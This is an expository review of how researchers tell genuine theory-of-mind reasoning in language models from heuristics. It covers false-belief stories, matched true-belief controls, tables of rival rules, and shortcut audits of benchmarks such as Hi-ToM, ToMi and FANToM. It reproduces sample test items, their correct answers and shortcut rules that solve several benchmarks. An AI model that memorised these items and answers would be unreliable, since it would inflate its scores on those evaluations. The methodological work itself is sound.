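# Control conditions and counterfactual designs for telling mindreading from heuristics in language models

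## False-belief tests and the two explanations of a correct answer

Mindreading, also called theory of mind, is the ability to work out what another agent believes, knows or wants, and to use that to predict what the agent will do. Since the 1980s psychologists have looked for it in young children mainly with false-belief tests. The experimenter tells or acts out a story in which a character comes to believe something untrue, then asks a question whose answer depends on that belief. Researchers now give written versions of these tests to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The stronger models get most of the classic items right. Researchers disagree about what that shows, because a model could answer correctly by working out the character's belief or by following a simpler rule that happens to give the same answer.

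### Two stories

In an unexpected-transfer test, someone moves an object while a character is away. Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023) contains a typical example. John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is out, Mark takes the cat from the basket, shuts it in a box and leaves for work. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. He should look in the basket, because he has no way of knowing about the box. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, calls the basket the start location and the box the end location.

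Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of test in 1983 to find out when children can represent another person's belief as wrong, keeping it separate from what they themselves know. Their abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, describes children aged three to nine watching two sketches in which a character put an object in one place and someone moved it in his absence. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the start location in both sketches, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten the start location in only about 20% of their errors.

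The belief in the test has to be false because behaviour based on a true belief can be predicted from the facts alone. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace this reasoning to Daniel Dennett and other philosophers who commented on a 1978 paper about chimpanzees. If an animal knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another animal searching for food, it can predict that the other will go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there. When the other animal has a false belief about where the food is, that prediction is wrong. So the test began as a defence against one shortcut, "people look for things where the things are". The version that most psychologists now use, with two dolls called Sally and Anne, is a simplification that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith made for *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985).

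An unexpected-contents test uses a container with a misleading label. In Kosinski's example, a bag holds popcorn, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before, and reads the label without looking inside, so she should believe that it holds chocolate. Unlike John's belief about the cat, which was true until Mark moved it, Sam's belief was false from the start.

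### Putting the question to a model

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text, so the simplest way to test it is to stop the story in the middle of a sentence. Kosinski followed the cat story with "John will look for the cat in the" and recorded the next word. In a separate run he used "The cat jumps out of the" to check that the model had kept track of where the cat really was. GPT-4 completed the first sentence with "basket" and the second with "box". Kosinski preferred unfinished sentences to open questions because a model can answer "What is in the bag?" in many ways, which makes hundreds of thousands of replies hard to mark.

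Other researchers ask the model questions. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists short free answers, true-or-false questions and multiple choice among the common formats, and notes that sentence completion is often used for base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. Multiple choice is easy to mark, but the wording of the options can give away the answer. If the correct option tends to share more words with the question than the wrong one does, a model can pick it from the word overlap alone.

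A researcher with access to the probabilities can skip the reply and compare two words directly. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses the log odds of the two locations:

$$\log_2 \frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})}$$

A value of 0 means the model gives the two words equal probability, 1 means the start location is twice as likely as the end location, and −1 means it is half as likely. The correct answer is any value above 0 after a false-belief story, and any value of 0 or below after a true-belief story, in which the character knows about the move.

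Kosinski estimated similar probabilities by drawing 1,000 completions of each prompt. For John's search, GPT-4 produced "basket" 99.4% of the time and "box" 0.6%, giving log odds of about 7.4. The two methods can disagree about the same model. Kosinski marked some models wrong for completing a sentence about a detective's belief with "valuable evidence", because the key allowed only "bullets" or "pills". Log odds would have ignored that phrase and scored whichever of the two words was more likely.

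The wording of the prompt matters too. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, cites GPT-3.5's results on the popcorn bag task from the first version of Kosinski's study. The probability of "chocolate" was 99% after "She believes that the bag is full of" and 82% after a less direct prompt about what Sam loves eating. Both count as passes, but a study that used only the first prompt would suggest a stronger preference for "chocolate" than one that used only the second.

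### Mindreading or a heuristic

On the mindreading account, a model that answers "basket" has registered that John put the cat there and was away when Mark moved it. The model represents John as still believing that the cat is in the basket, and it uses that belief to predict where he will look.

On the other account, the model uses a heuristic, a rule that yields correct answers on some items without representing what the character believes. In the cat story, the rule "name the start location" is enough. The cat starts in the basket, so the rule gives "basket". The rule does not use John's absence, so it would give the same answer if the story never mentioned that he had gone out. Swapping the containers does not expose the heuristic. If the cat starts in the box and ends up in the basket, John should look in the box, and the rule gives "box". In every standard transfer story the character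 misses the move, so the rule scores 100%, as a perfect mindreader would.

Kosinski also fed GPT-4 the cat story one sentence at a time and repeated the prompt at each step. The probability that John would look in the basket rose to about 100% when he put the cat there and stayed there to the end, even after Mark moved the cat. Kosinski counts this as tracking John's belief, but a model that always named the start location would produce the same result, because the start location never changes. His popcorn story is harder to explain with a simple rule like "repeat the label". GPT-4 predicted that Sam would say "popcorn" after the opening sentence, shifted towards "chocolate" when the story mentioned the label, and predicted "chocolate" with certainty only once the story made clear that she did not look inside.

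A model could pick up such rules in several ways. Ullman suggests that repeated exposure to Sally-and-Anne stories in training could leave a model fixed on the pattern of people looking for things where they are not. A model could also have memorized particular test items and their answers. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that critics raised this objection when GPT-4 reached human level on a collection of published tests, which its training data probably included. General knowledge can also produce a correct answer, even without any exposure to psychology experiments. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are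 usually kept there.

Wimmer and Perner's study included a partial check on the start-location rule. After the search question, the character wanted either to mislead a rival about the object's location or to help a friend find it. Because he believes the object is at the start location, he should send the friend there and the rival to the other place. A child who always named the start location would give the wrong answer for the rival. Of the children who had answered the search question correctly, 85% answered correctly for both the friend and the rival. These children were not just repeating one location, but they could still have done this by adding a rule that liars point to the other place.

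Developmental psychologists have a similar argument about infants, who seem sensitive to false beliefs years before they can pass the standard test. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, hold that infants rely on implicit knowledge of regularities in people's behavior, and that only the standard test requires a child to consider how another person sees his own reasons for acting.

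### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about language models comes from conflating two questions: whether a model gives the same answers as people, and whether it computes them in the same way. In their notation, a person observes an action $A$ and infers a mental state $M$ by some process $f$, while a model goes from the same $A$ to an output $M'$ by a process $f'$. The answers match if $M = M'$, and the computations match if $f = f'$. The second claim is stronger because different processes can produce the same output.

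They illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and places a mirror in front of it. If the subject reaches for its own forehead, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. Suppose an engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in its field of view. The robot would pass the test, but this would not show that it recognises itself. The test could still be useful for children, because there is independent reason to think that they do not follow the engineer's rule.

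Hu and colleagues think that tests of language models should examine the computation behind an answer. But a model might represent beliefs and reason from them quite differently from a human, so it is unclear whether that computation has to match the human one. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, avoid the comparison with people by looking for a coherent and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, human-like or not. This standard is more useful for telling mindreading from heuristics, because a process can differ from the human one and still represent what someone believes.

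The distinction helps with the best-known dispute in the field. In the first version of his study, in February 2023, Kosinski concluded that the best models solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. This seemed to leave a choice between crediting the models with theory of mind and doubting the tests. Ullman made small changes to the stories and found that GPT-3.5 now got them wrong. He rejected that choice, arguing that a test can be sound for children and still prove little about a machine trained on vastly more text. Kosinski replied that a few hand-picked failures do not show how often a model fails, and he found that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks in a revised, harder battery, on par with six-year-olds.

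Hu and colleagues observe that most of the evidence for mindreading in language models concerns whether their answers match people's, while most of the evidence against it comes from tests of whether they compute those answers as people do. Both sets of findings can be true of one model, since it may give the same answers as people but reach them differently.

### Control conditions and counterfactual stories

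A control condition is a second version of a test that changes one factor and keeps as much else as possible the same, to show whether the answers depend on that factor. For stories, this is usually a counterfactual version, in which one fact is different and everything that follows from it changes accordingly. For example, if John stays in the room and watches Mark move the cat, he has a true belief and should look in the box. The heuristic "name the start location" still gives "basket", so the two explanations predict different answers here, although they predict the same answer for the original story.

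A control can detect a rule only if following that rule gives a wrong answer. Swapping the basket and the box detects a model that simply favors the word "basket", but not one that uses the start-location rule, which still gives the right answer. Letting John watch the move detects the start-location rule, because the right answer is then the new location.

This is why a single accuracy figure on false-belief items cannot decide between the explanations. Take four ways of answering, and a set with equal numbers of false-belief stories and true-belief controls:

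| How the answers arise | False-belief items | True-belief controls | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the character's belief, without error | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always the start location | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always the end location | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| A coin toss between the two | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The top two rows are identical on false-belief items alone. Averaging over both kinds of story separates them but makes the other three rows look the same, so the two scores have to be reported separately. Real models fall between the rows. Those in *Developmental Trajectories* were generally more accurate when the character should know where the object was. The start-location rule would produce the opposite pattern. The result fits a bias towards the object's actual location, a shortcut that false-belief tests were designed to rule out.

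Averages can also hide the most informative item. Ullman compares this to a machine that correctly answers 100 problems like 5 × 5 and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its accuracy is above 99%, but the one failure suggests that it has memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

A failed control needs to be interpreted as carefully as a passed item, because a model can fail for reasons other than a lack of mindreading. Bloom and German point out that a child who takes the Sally-and-Anne test must follow two characters, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. These are auxiliary demands, things the test requires besides mindreading, and changing the story can easily add more. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the demands of each test and write further controls for them.

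Passing a false-belief test is also limited evidence of mindreading. In Kosinski's original cat story, Mark moves the cat "while John is away", and the version in which John watches lacks those words. A model could get both stories right by naming the cat's original location when the story contains "away" and its new location otherwise.

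## Writing each rival account as a rule and running it on the items

The claim that a model "uses heuristics" predicts no particular answer to any item, so no result can count against it. To make the claim testable, a researcher has to write the suspected heuristic as a rule specific enough that another person or a short program could apply it to every story and get exactly one answer. The researcher should run the rule on the items before testing the model, because only items that the rule gets wrong can distinguish a model that uses the rule from one that infers mental states.

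### A catalogue of rules

These rules all apply to an unexpected-transfer story, though the copying rule gives an answer only when the story mentions a single candidate.

| Rule | Answer it gives | Story that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Where the object is now | The character misses the move |
| Always-start | Where the object was first | The character learns of the move |
| Recency | The container that the story mentions last | The last container is the wrong one |
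| Copying | The only candidate that the story mentions | The story mentions two candidates |
| Absence | The start location if the character left, otherwise the end location | The character leaves but still learns of the move, or stays but misses it |
| Informed-character | The end location if the character learned of the move, otherwise the start location | A more complicated story, discussed below |

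The rules differ in how much of the story they use. The recency rule uses only word order, which does affect some models' answers. To follow the absence rule, a model has to pick out one character and register whether she went away, so it is already tracking part of the plot.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, checked whether their own items could be answered by copying. In one item, Ben thinks that a cup is blue, Anna knows that it is really red, and the model has to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The right answer is "blue". A model with 3 billion parameters got only 28% of such items right, but 94% of a variant that mentioned just one colour, where copying is enough. Guessing between the two colours would give 50%, but following a wrong rule can push the score lower. Steele and colleagues attribute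 the 28% to a pull towards the cup's real colour, which is the reality rule.

### Six items about a book

Suppose that Nadia puts a book in the box and Tom later moves it to the basket. Nadia wants the book, and the model has to complete the sentence "Nadia will look for the book in the". The researcher writes six versions:

- In A and B, Nadia goes out to the garden before Tom moves the book, and comes back afterwards. A ends with "The book is now in the basket, not in the box", so "box" is the last container that the model reads. B ends with "The book is not in the box now. It is in the basket."
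- In C and D, Nadia stays and watches Tom. C ends on "box" and D on "basket".
- In E, Nadia goes out to the garden but watches the room on her phone, through a camera. The story ends on "box".
- In F, Nadia stays in the room but sleeps through the move. The story ends on "basket".

Running the rules by hand gives this table, with wrong answers in italics.

| | A: absent | B: absent | C: present | D: present | E: left, watches by camera | F: in the room, asleep | Correct |
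|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last container mentioned | box | basket | box | basket | box | basket | |
| Mindreading | box | box | basket | basket | basket | box | 6 of 6 |
| Absence | box | box | basket | basket | *box* | *basket* | 4 of 6 |
| Reality | *basket* | *basket* | basket | basket | basket | *basket* | 3 of 6 |
| Always-start | box | box | *box* | *box* | *box* | box | 3 of 6 |
| Recency | box | *basket* | *box* | basket | *box* | *basket* | 2 of 6 |

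Items A to D already make up a careful small experiment, with true-belief controls and both endings for each story. The reality, always-start and recency rules get only two of the four right, so a model that gets all four is not following any of them. But the absence rule also gets all four. Only items E and F separate it from a rule about knowing, because in ordinary stories people who leave miss what happens and people who stay see it.

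The pattern of answers is more informative than the total score. A model that gets A to D right and fails E and F scores 4 of 6, and all six of its answers match the absence rule. A model that gets A, D, E and F right and fails B and C also scores 4 of 6, but no rule in the table produces those answers. A model guessing at random between two answers would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching a given rule on all six items. This figure holds only if the researcher picked the rule beforehand, which is one reason to register the table before testing.

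Of these six items, E ends on "box" and F on "basket", which are also the answers that the absence rule gives. A model that fails both could be following either the absence rule or the recency rule, and only its answers to B and C can show which. Adding a version of E that ends on "basket" and a version of F that ends on "box" fixes this. Over the eight items, mindreading gets all 8 right, while the absence, reality, always-start and recency rules each get exactly 4 right, each with a different pattern of errors.

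One model may follow different rules for different questions. *CARD* (2026) reports on four vision-language models. In some of its scenes, a character has to decide whether to release a lever that holds a gate, and may be too far away to see whether a traveller has crossed. The experiment varied what happened separately from what the character could see. The models' answers about what the character knew followed what the character could see, but their answers about what the character believed followed what had actually happened, as the reality rule predicts.

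### A rule that tracks who was informed

The informed-character rule names the right container in all six items, and in all eight of the longer set. It relies on whether Nadia learns of the move, which she does in C, D and E but not in A, B and F. A mindreader relies on the same fact, so changing the word order or adding another camera or nap cannot distinguish the rule from mindreading.

A story with more events can show where the rule fails. If Tom moves the book to the basket while Nadia watches, then moves it to a drawer after she leaves, she should look in the basket. The rule gives "box", because she did not learn of the last move and the book started in the box. In another version, Tom phones Nadia in the garden and falsely tells her that he has put the book in the drawer. She should look in the drawer, but the rule can only give "box" or "basket".

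The obvious repair is to name the last location the character saw or heard about, which gives the right answer in both stories. To apply this rule, a system has to record the location Nadia last saw or heard about separately from the book's real location, keep that record while the facts change, update it when she gets news, and use it to answer the question. Such a record represents what Nadia believes about the book, even when she is wrong. By the definition of a heuristic used here, the repaired rule is therefore a simple form of mindreading rather than a rival to it.

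The rule is limited. If Nadia knows that Tom always lies about where he puts things, she will ignore his call, but the rule still predicts that she will look in the drawer. It also can't be used to infer what she believes from where she looks. Hu and colleagues recommend building tests around a general computation, such as inferring beliefs and goals from actions, because nobody can write a test for every behaviour that mindreading makes possible.

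Researchers have already turned the repaired rule into programs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes a list of events, each marked with who had access to it, and looks up the latest event that bears on the question. Given correct lists for 90 questions, the program answered all of them correctly, but accuracy fell to 73.1% when language models wrote the lists from the stories. The generator for ToMi, a dataset introduced in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019), also tracks every character's beliefs as it writes a story, and uses them to classify the story as true-belief or false-belief. Any item with a definite answer can be solved by some exact procedure, so a program's perfect score is a serious objection to a test if the program ignores what the character could know, but not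 if it tracks beliefs.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws the harsher conclusion that tests like MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM mostly measure whether a model can read a story correctly and keep track of events, and that they demand little reasoning about beliefs. Both tests are collections of stories about people in a household. In the paper's system, a language model first translates a story into a list of simple actions, such as moving, opening or telling. A program then carries out the actions in order and records where everything is and what each character has seen and heard. The language model answers the question from that record. With the record, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 88.3% on MMToM-QA and from 41.8% to 88.8% on MuMa-ToM. People score 82.5% and 93.5%.

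Yi and colleagues' own figures leave room for doubt. On MMToM-QA, GPT-4o answered 85.3% of the belief questions correctly without the program and 91.0% with it. Most of the improvement came from questions about goals, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. The program also left GPT-4o to infer what a character wanted or believed from what she had seen. Of 40 remaining errors that Yi and colleagues read through, 27 were failures at that step. In one, Karen saw chips in a microwave and left them there, and the model concluded that she was looking for chips. The dispute is also partly about words. Yi and colleagues classify keeping a record of what each character has seen as event tracking, but this report treats it as a large part of mindreading.

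A model can also fail at either step of the informed-character rule, establishing who learned of the change or using that to answer the question. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) attributes GPT-4's mistakes on altered stories about transparent containers to the first step. GPT-4 succeeded once the story said that the character could see through the material. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) found difficulty with the second step. Models still did worse on false-belief stories than on true-belief ones when the researchers told them exactly who had perceived what.

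### Searching eight benchmarks for rules

Researchers using someone else's items can run the same kind of check on a whole benchmark, a published set of items for comparing models. Le and colleagues built ToMi because a system could solve earlier benchmarks without theory of mind by using regularities in the data. They tried to remove such regularities from ToMi by controlling which answers were correct.

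In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models on Hi-ToM, a benchmark with questions up to the fourth order. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks an object is, and a second-order question asks where Anna thinks Ben thinks it is. Higher-order questions should be harder, but the trained model got over 95% of the third- and fourth-order questions right and only 89.5% of the easier ones. Its written reasoning often made no sense. The odd scores led the researchers to look for shortcuts, and by reading the items by hand they found a rule that almost always worked: name the place where the object was when the first-named character left.

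They then checked eight benchmarks in a more systematic way. They gave a language model a small sample of questions with answers, balanced by topic, order and correct answer, and asked it to list rules that might work. They wrote each rule $h$ as a short program and measured its accuracy $A(h)$ on questions outside the sample. They accepted it as a shortcut if

$$A(h) - A_0 \ge 0.2, \qquad A_0 = \max\{1/K,\ A_{\text{majority}}\}$$

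where $1/K$ is the accuracy of guessing among $K$ answers and $A_{\text{majority}}$ is the accuracy of always giving the commonest one. A rule had to beat the better of the two by 20 percentage points, and a binomial test had to put the chance of such a result below 5%. They ran the whole search three times.

They also measured how well superficial features, such as an option's length or the words it shares with the story, predicted whether it was correct. Their scale runs from 0, where the features carry no information about the right answer, to 1, where the features fully determine it. They flagged any benchmark that scored 0.15 or higher.

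Four of the eight benchmarks failed: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM. On these, the coded rules beat GPT-4o by more than 10 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Rule | Accuracy where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Name the object's place when the first-named character left | 95% overall, 99% at third and fourth order |
| ExploreToM | If the question asks for a room, name the only or most prominent one | 98% |
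| ExploreToM | If it asks for a container, name the last one mentioned | 72% |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the final container | 100% |
| ToMi | If it contains "beginning", name the first container | 98% |
| FANToM | If asked whether someone knows a fact, say yes if the name appears in the short version of the conversation | 85% |
| FANToM | If one of two options contains "does not provide", choose the other | 100% |

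Some of these rules matter more than others. A perfect mindreader would also answer "Where is the apple really?" with the final container, because the question is about the apple's location. ToMi's two rules together score 75% on the full benchmark, but that score is not evidence about its belief questions. The success of the "does not provide" rule is evidence of a defect in the items, because the rule finds the answer from the wording of the options without any information about the people in the conversation.

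Hi-ToM's rule of remembering where the object was when Anna left is the right way to work out her belief on first-order questions, provided that she learns nothing later. On fourth-order questions, the same rule uses only one of the four characters in the question. If it still gets 99% right, the answers hardly ever depend on the other three.

The acceptance threshold can also miss a rule that works on only some types of item. In the six items about the book, each container is the right answer three times, so the baseline is 50% and a rule would have to reach 70% to meet the threshold. The absence rule gets 67%, so it would be missed even though it answers all four standard stories correctly. A rule's accuracy is therefore worth calculating separately for each type of item.

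A rule's score also depends on the accuracy of the answer key. Every Hi-ToM question appears twice, with different prompts, and You and colleagues found that the two copies have different official answers for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions. A fixed rule gives both copies the same answer, so it could get at most 77% of the fourth-order copies right. Zhong and colleagues' 99% presumably comes from part of the data, or from one copy of each question. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) found that some ToMi stories were unclear about where a container was, and added sentences that state the location.

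Zhong and colleagues tested what happens to a model that learns from a benchmark with shortcuts. They trained two models on ExploreToM by three methods. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 49.5% to at least 93.2% on ExploreToM but dropped from 38.5% to 32.5% or lower on Hi-ToM. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 62.0% to at least 94.3% on ExploreToM but dropped from 43.6% to 35.3% or lower on Hi-ToM. What the models learned did not carry over to Hi-ToM, but Hi-ToM is a poor test of what they failed to learn because it has a shortcut of its own.

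The other four benchmarks (OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM) passed. *ToMATO* (2025) had already reported a similar check on wording, in which 1.16% of the words in its answer options were statistically linked to being right or wrong, compared with 4.49% for FANToM. Yi and colleagues' record-keeping program helped greatly on MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM, and Yi and colleagues think that these two benchmarks mostly test record-keeping. Zhong and colleagues call the same two free of shortcuts. Both claims can be true, because the rules that Zhong and colleagues screened for were far simpler than a program that tracks what every character has seen and heard.

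### Sorting questions by whether a shortcut works

You et al. started from the structure of the questions. A question can mention four characters and still depend on a single event. For example, Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan might all watch someone move a cake, each knowing that the others are watching. Amy then thinks that Ben thinks that Carol thinks that Dan thinks the cake is where it really is, so the reality rule gives the right answer.

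They therefore count events instead of characters. For a question about Amy and Ben, the first layer is where Amy thinks the cake is, and the second is where she thinks Ben thinks it is. For each layer, they find the latest event that settles it. If $s_j$ is the event that settles the first $j$ layers of a question with $k$ layers, the question's effective order is

$$r = |\{s_1, \ldots, s_k\}|$$

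which is the number of different events in the list. Suppose that Ben leaves and Amy then sees the cake move. The move settles her own belief, and an earlier event settles what she thinks Ben believes, so $r = 2$. If they watch the move together, $r = 1$.

By this count, most questions in three existing benchmarks are easier than their labels suggest. Only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions need a separate event for each layer. The figure is 6.6% for ExploreToM's second-order questions about locations and 2.5% (3 of 120) for Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the right answer is either the object's real location or the answer to a version of the question with fewer characters. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that a rule about one character is enough.

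You and colleagues then wrote their own benchmark, HopToM. It has 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event, and 800 controls in which layers share an event or a simpler question has the same answer. Separate events alone do not keep shortcuts out, because two different events can put the cake in the same place. They therefore sorted the questions again. A question is shortcut-solvable if its answer matches any of these:

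- the answer to a shorter version of the question;
- what the first or the last character named in the question believes;
- where the object actually is.

All other questions are shortcut-resistant.

They compared two open-weight models on questions of second order and above, using only questions with a separate event for every layer.

| Model | Shortcut-solvable | Shortcut-resistant |
|---|---|---|
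| Gemma 4 31B | 64% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56% | 10% |

The errors support the same conclusion. When Gemma got a fourth-order question wrong, its answer was correct for a shorter version of the question 75% of the time, compared with 50% for Qwen3. Some of these matches will be accidental, because a fourth-order question has three shorter versions and their answers may cover several of the places in the story. The percentages in the table also pool four orders of question, so part of the gap could come from a different mix of easy and hard questions in the two columns.

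You et al. report the strongest models' results by order but do not divide them in this way. Without extended reasoning, four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones. With extended reasoning, the fourth-order average rose to 60.5%.

People find these questions hard too. Twenty adults each answered questions about three stories, without being able to reread them. At fourth order they got 41.7% of the controls right and 6.7% of the questions with a separate event for every layer. These scores don't show that the adults cannot work out what others believe, and a model's low score on such questions may likewise reflect auxiliary demands such as memory. The comparison is more useful for judging high scores, which are weak evidence of fourth-order mindreading if most of the fourth-order questions have the same answer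 as a simpler question.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Both audits rely on a list of suspected rules, so neither can detect a rule missing from it. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some shortcuts may remain. They estimate that a language model finds 80% of the simple shortcuts, but nobody can calculate that share without knowing how many simple shortcuts exist.

Their own data suggest that some cues remained in OpenToM and ToMATO, although both benchmarks had passed the audit. They had GPT-5 make small changes to the stories that reversed the right answer, for instance by replacing "like" with "dislike". A model that had learned OpenToM from questions and correct answers alone fell from 83.1% to 66.0% on the changed stories, and on ToMATO it fell from 87.9% to 73.8%. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering fell less, from 89.1% to 81.2% on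 OpenToM and from 90.0% to 85.3% on ToMATO. Training on questions and answers alone had apparently taught the model cues that the audit missed. Some of the drop occurred because a few changed stories no longer had a clear answer.

A model can get some fifth-order questions in HopToM right by naming an early location, a rule that You et al. did not plan for. Each added layer of a question depends on an earlier event, so the deepest layer usually depends on one of the first events in the story. You et al. suspect that this is why GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher at fifth order (36.0%) than at fourth (32.5%).

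The answer format can introduce further rules. You et al. gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same 900 questions in two formats. It got 34.0% right when it had to produce the answer and 92.4% right when it could choose from seven options. The options may have helped it rule out wrong answers, a strategy that no rule about the story, including the absence rule, would capture.

No finite set of items can exclude every possible rule, because anyone can add exceptions to a rule that fails. The absence rule gets all six items about the book right once it includes the exceptions "unless the story mentions a camera" and "unless the character is asleep". Hu and colleagues describe a multiplication machine whose owner patches it this way, adding every problem it gets wrong to its table of answers. A model whose developers keep training it on published test items could improve in the same way. The best check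 is a new story in which the character learns of the move, or misses it, for a reason that has not come up before. If Nadia goes out to the garden and sees Tom through the window, the patched rule still wrongly gives "box", because it has no exception for windows.

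## Matched controls for true belief, ignorance and outdated records

The most common matched control is the true-belief version of a story, in which the character knows what has happened. Other controls test whether a model treats characters as ignorant by default, or whether it handles an outdated photograph as well as it handles an outdated belief.

### Writing a true-belief control

Suppose that Nadia puts a book in the box and stands in the doorway, facing the street. Tom silently moves the book to the basket. Nadia wants the book, and the model has to complete "Nadia will look for the book in the". The right answer is "box". A researcher can turn this into a true-belief control as follows:

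1. Find the words that settle whether the character learns of the change. Here they are "facing the street".
2. Change only those words. If Nadia stands in the doorway "facing the room", she sees Tom move the book.
3. Compare the two versions word by word. They should have the same length, mention the same containers in the same order and end with the same question.
4. Work out the right answer to each version and check that it reverses, here from "box" to "basket".
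5. Swap the containers in both versions. This gives four stories, and a model that just prefers the word "box" will fail two of them.

The two versions differ by one word, but the model has to infer that someone facing the street has her back to the room. The researcher could remove this auxiliary demand by writing "Nadia sees Tom move the book" and "Nadia does not see Tom move the book", but the word "not" would then give the model an easy cue to which version it is reading.

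The check in step 4 matters because some true-belief controls have the same right answer as the story they are meant to control. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 with human participants on a range of tests, including unexpected transfer. In its true-belief control, the second character leaves the hidden object alone and moves a different one, so the first character should look in the original place, as in the false-belief version. The control was designed to detect models that name the last location mentioned, and it does. It can't detect a model that always names the start location, because that rule passes both versions. All the models answered nearly all of these stories correctly, and Strachan and colleagues accept that something simpler than belief tracking may explain this.

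### Kosinski's 40 tasks

The first version of Kosinski's study had no true-belief controls, but he added them in 2023 after comments from reviewers. The 2024 published version has 40 tasks, half on unexpected contents and half on unexpected transfer. Each task has a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and a reversed copy of each, in which the two locations (or the label and the contents) swap. After each story, the model completes one sentence about the facts and one about what the character believes or will do. That makes 16 prompts per task and 640 in all, and a model solves a task only if it gets all 16 right.

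In the task about the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate", Sam should think that the bag holds popcorn in each of the controls:

- *Open container*: Sam looks inside before she reads the label.
- *Correct label*: the label reads "popcorn".
- *Informed protagonist*: a cousin phones Sam and tells her that the bag has popcorn in it, and Sam believes her.

The task about John's cat has these controls:

- *Present protagonist*: John watches Mark move the cat from the basket to the box. Both of them then go to work, and John comes home later.
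- *Informed protagonist*: Mark moves the cat while John is away, then phones to tell him that it is in the box, and John believes him.
- *No transfer*: while John is away, Mark takes the cat out of the basket, plays with it and puts it back.

The table below shows where John will look according to each of five rules, with wrong answers in italics. The absence rule here gives the start location if John left before Mark touched the cat, and the end location otherwise.

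| | False belief | Present | Informed | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | basket | box | box | basket |
| Always-start | basket | *basket* | *basket* | basket |
| Reality | *box* | box | box | basket |
| Recency | *box* | box | box | basket |
| Absence | basket | box | *basket* | basket |
| The character is always wrong | basket | *basket* | *basket* | *box* |

No rule passes every story. The absence rule fails only the phone-call story. The reality and recency rules pass all three controls and fail only the original false-belief story, so the controls alone would not detect them. Similarly, in the popcorn task, repeating the label gives the right answer in the false-belief and correct-label stories, but not when Sam looks inside or her cousin phones.

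The prompts about the facts also catch models that overlook Mark's action. Such a model would correctly predict that John will look in the basket, but for the wrong reason. It would then fail the task by completing "The cat jumps out of the" with "basket".

Kosinski tested 11 models, all now several generations old. The smallest and oldest models solved none of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%, and GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%. GPT-4 solved 90% of the unexpected contents tasks and 60% of the unexpected transfer tasks.

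The controls lowered the older models' scores most. GPT-3-davinci-003 had solved 90% of the original tasks, but its score fell to 60% after Kosinski revised the stories and to 20% after he added the true-belief controls. So it failed the controls for about two-thirds of the revised tasks it had seemed to solve. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75% over both changes. One wrong answer in 16 is enough to fail a task, so some of these failures may be random errors rather than evidence that the model was following a rule.

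Pass-or-fail scoring also loses some of the information from the controls. GPT-4 passed all three, but when Sam had looked inside the bag, it still predicted "chocolate" in 11.5% of 1,000 completions. It never did so in the correct-label and informed versions. The label apparently still had some influence on GPT-4's predictions even after Sam had seen the popcorn.

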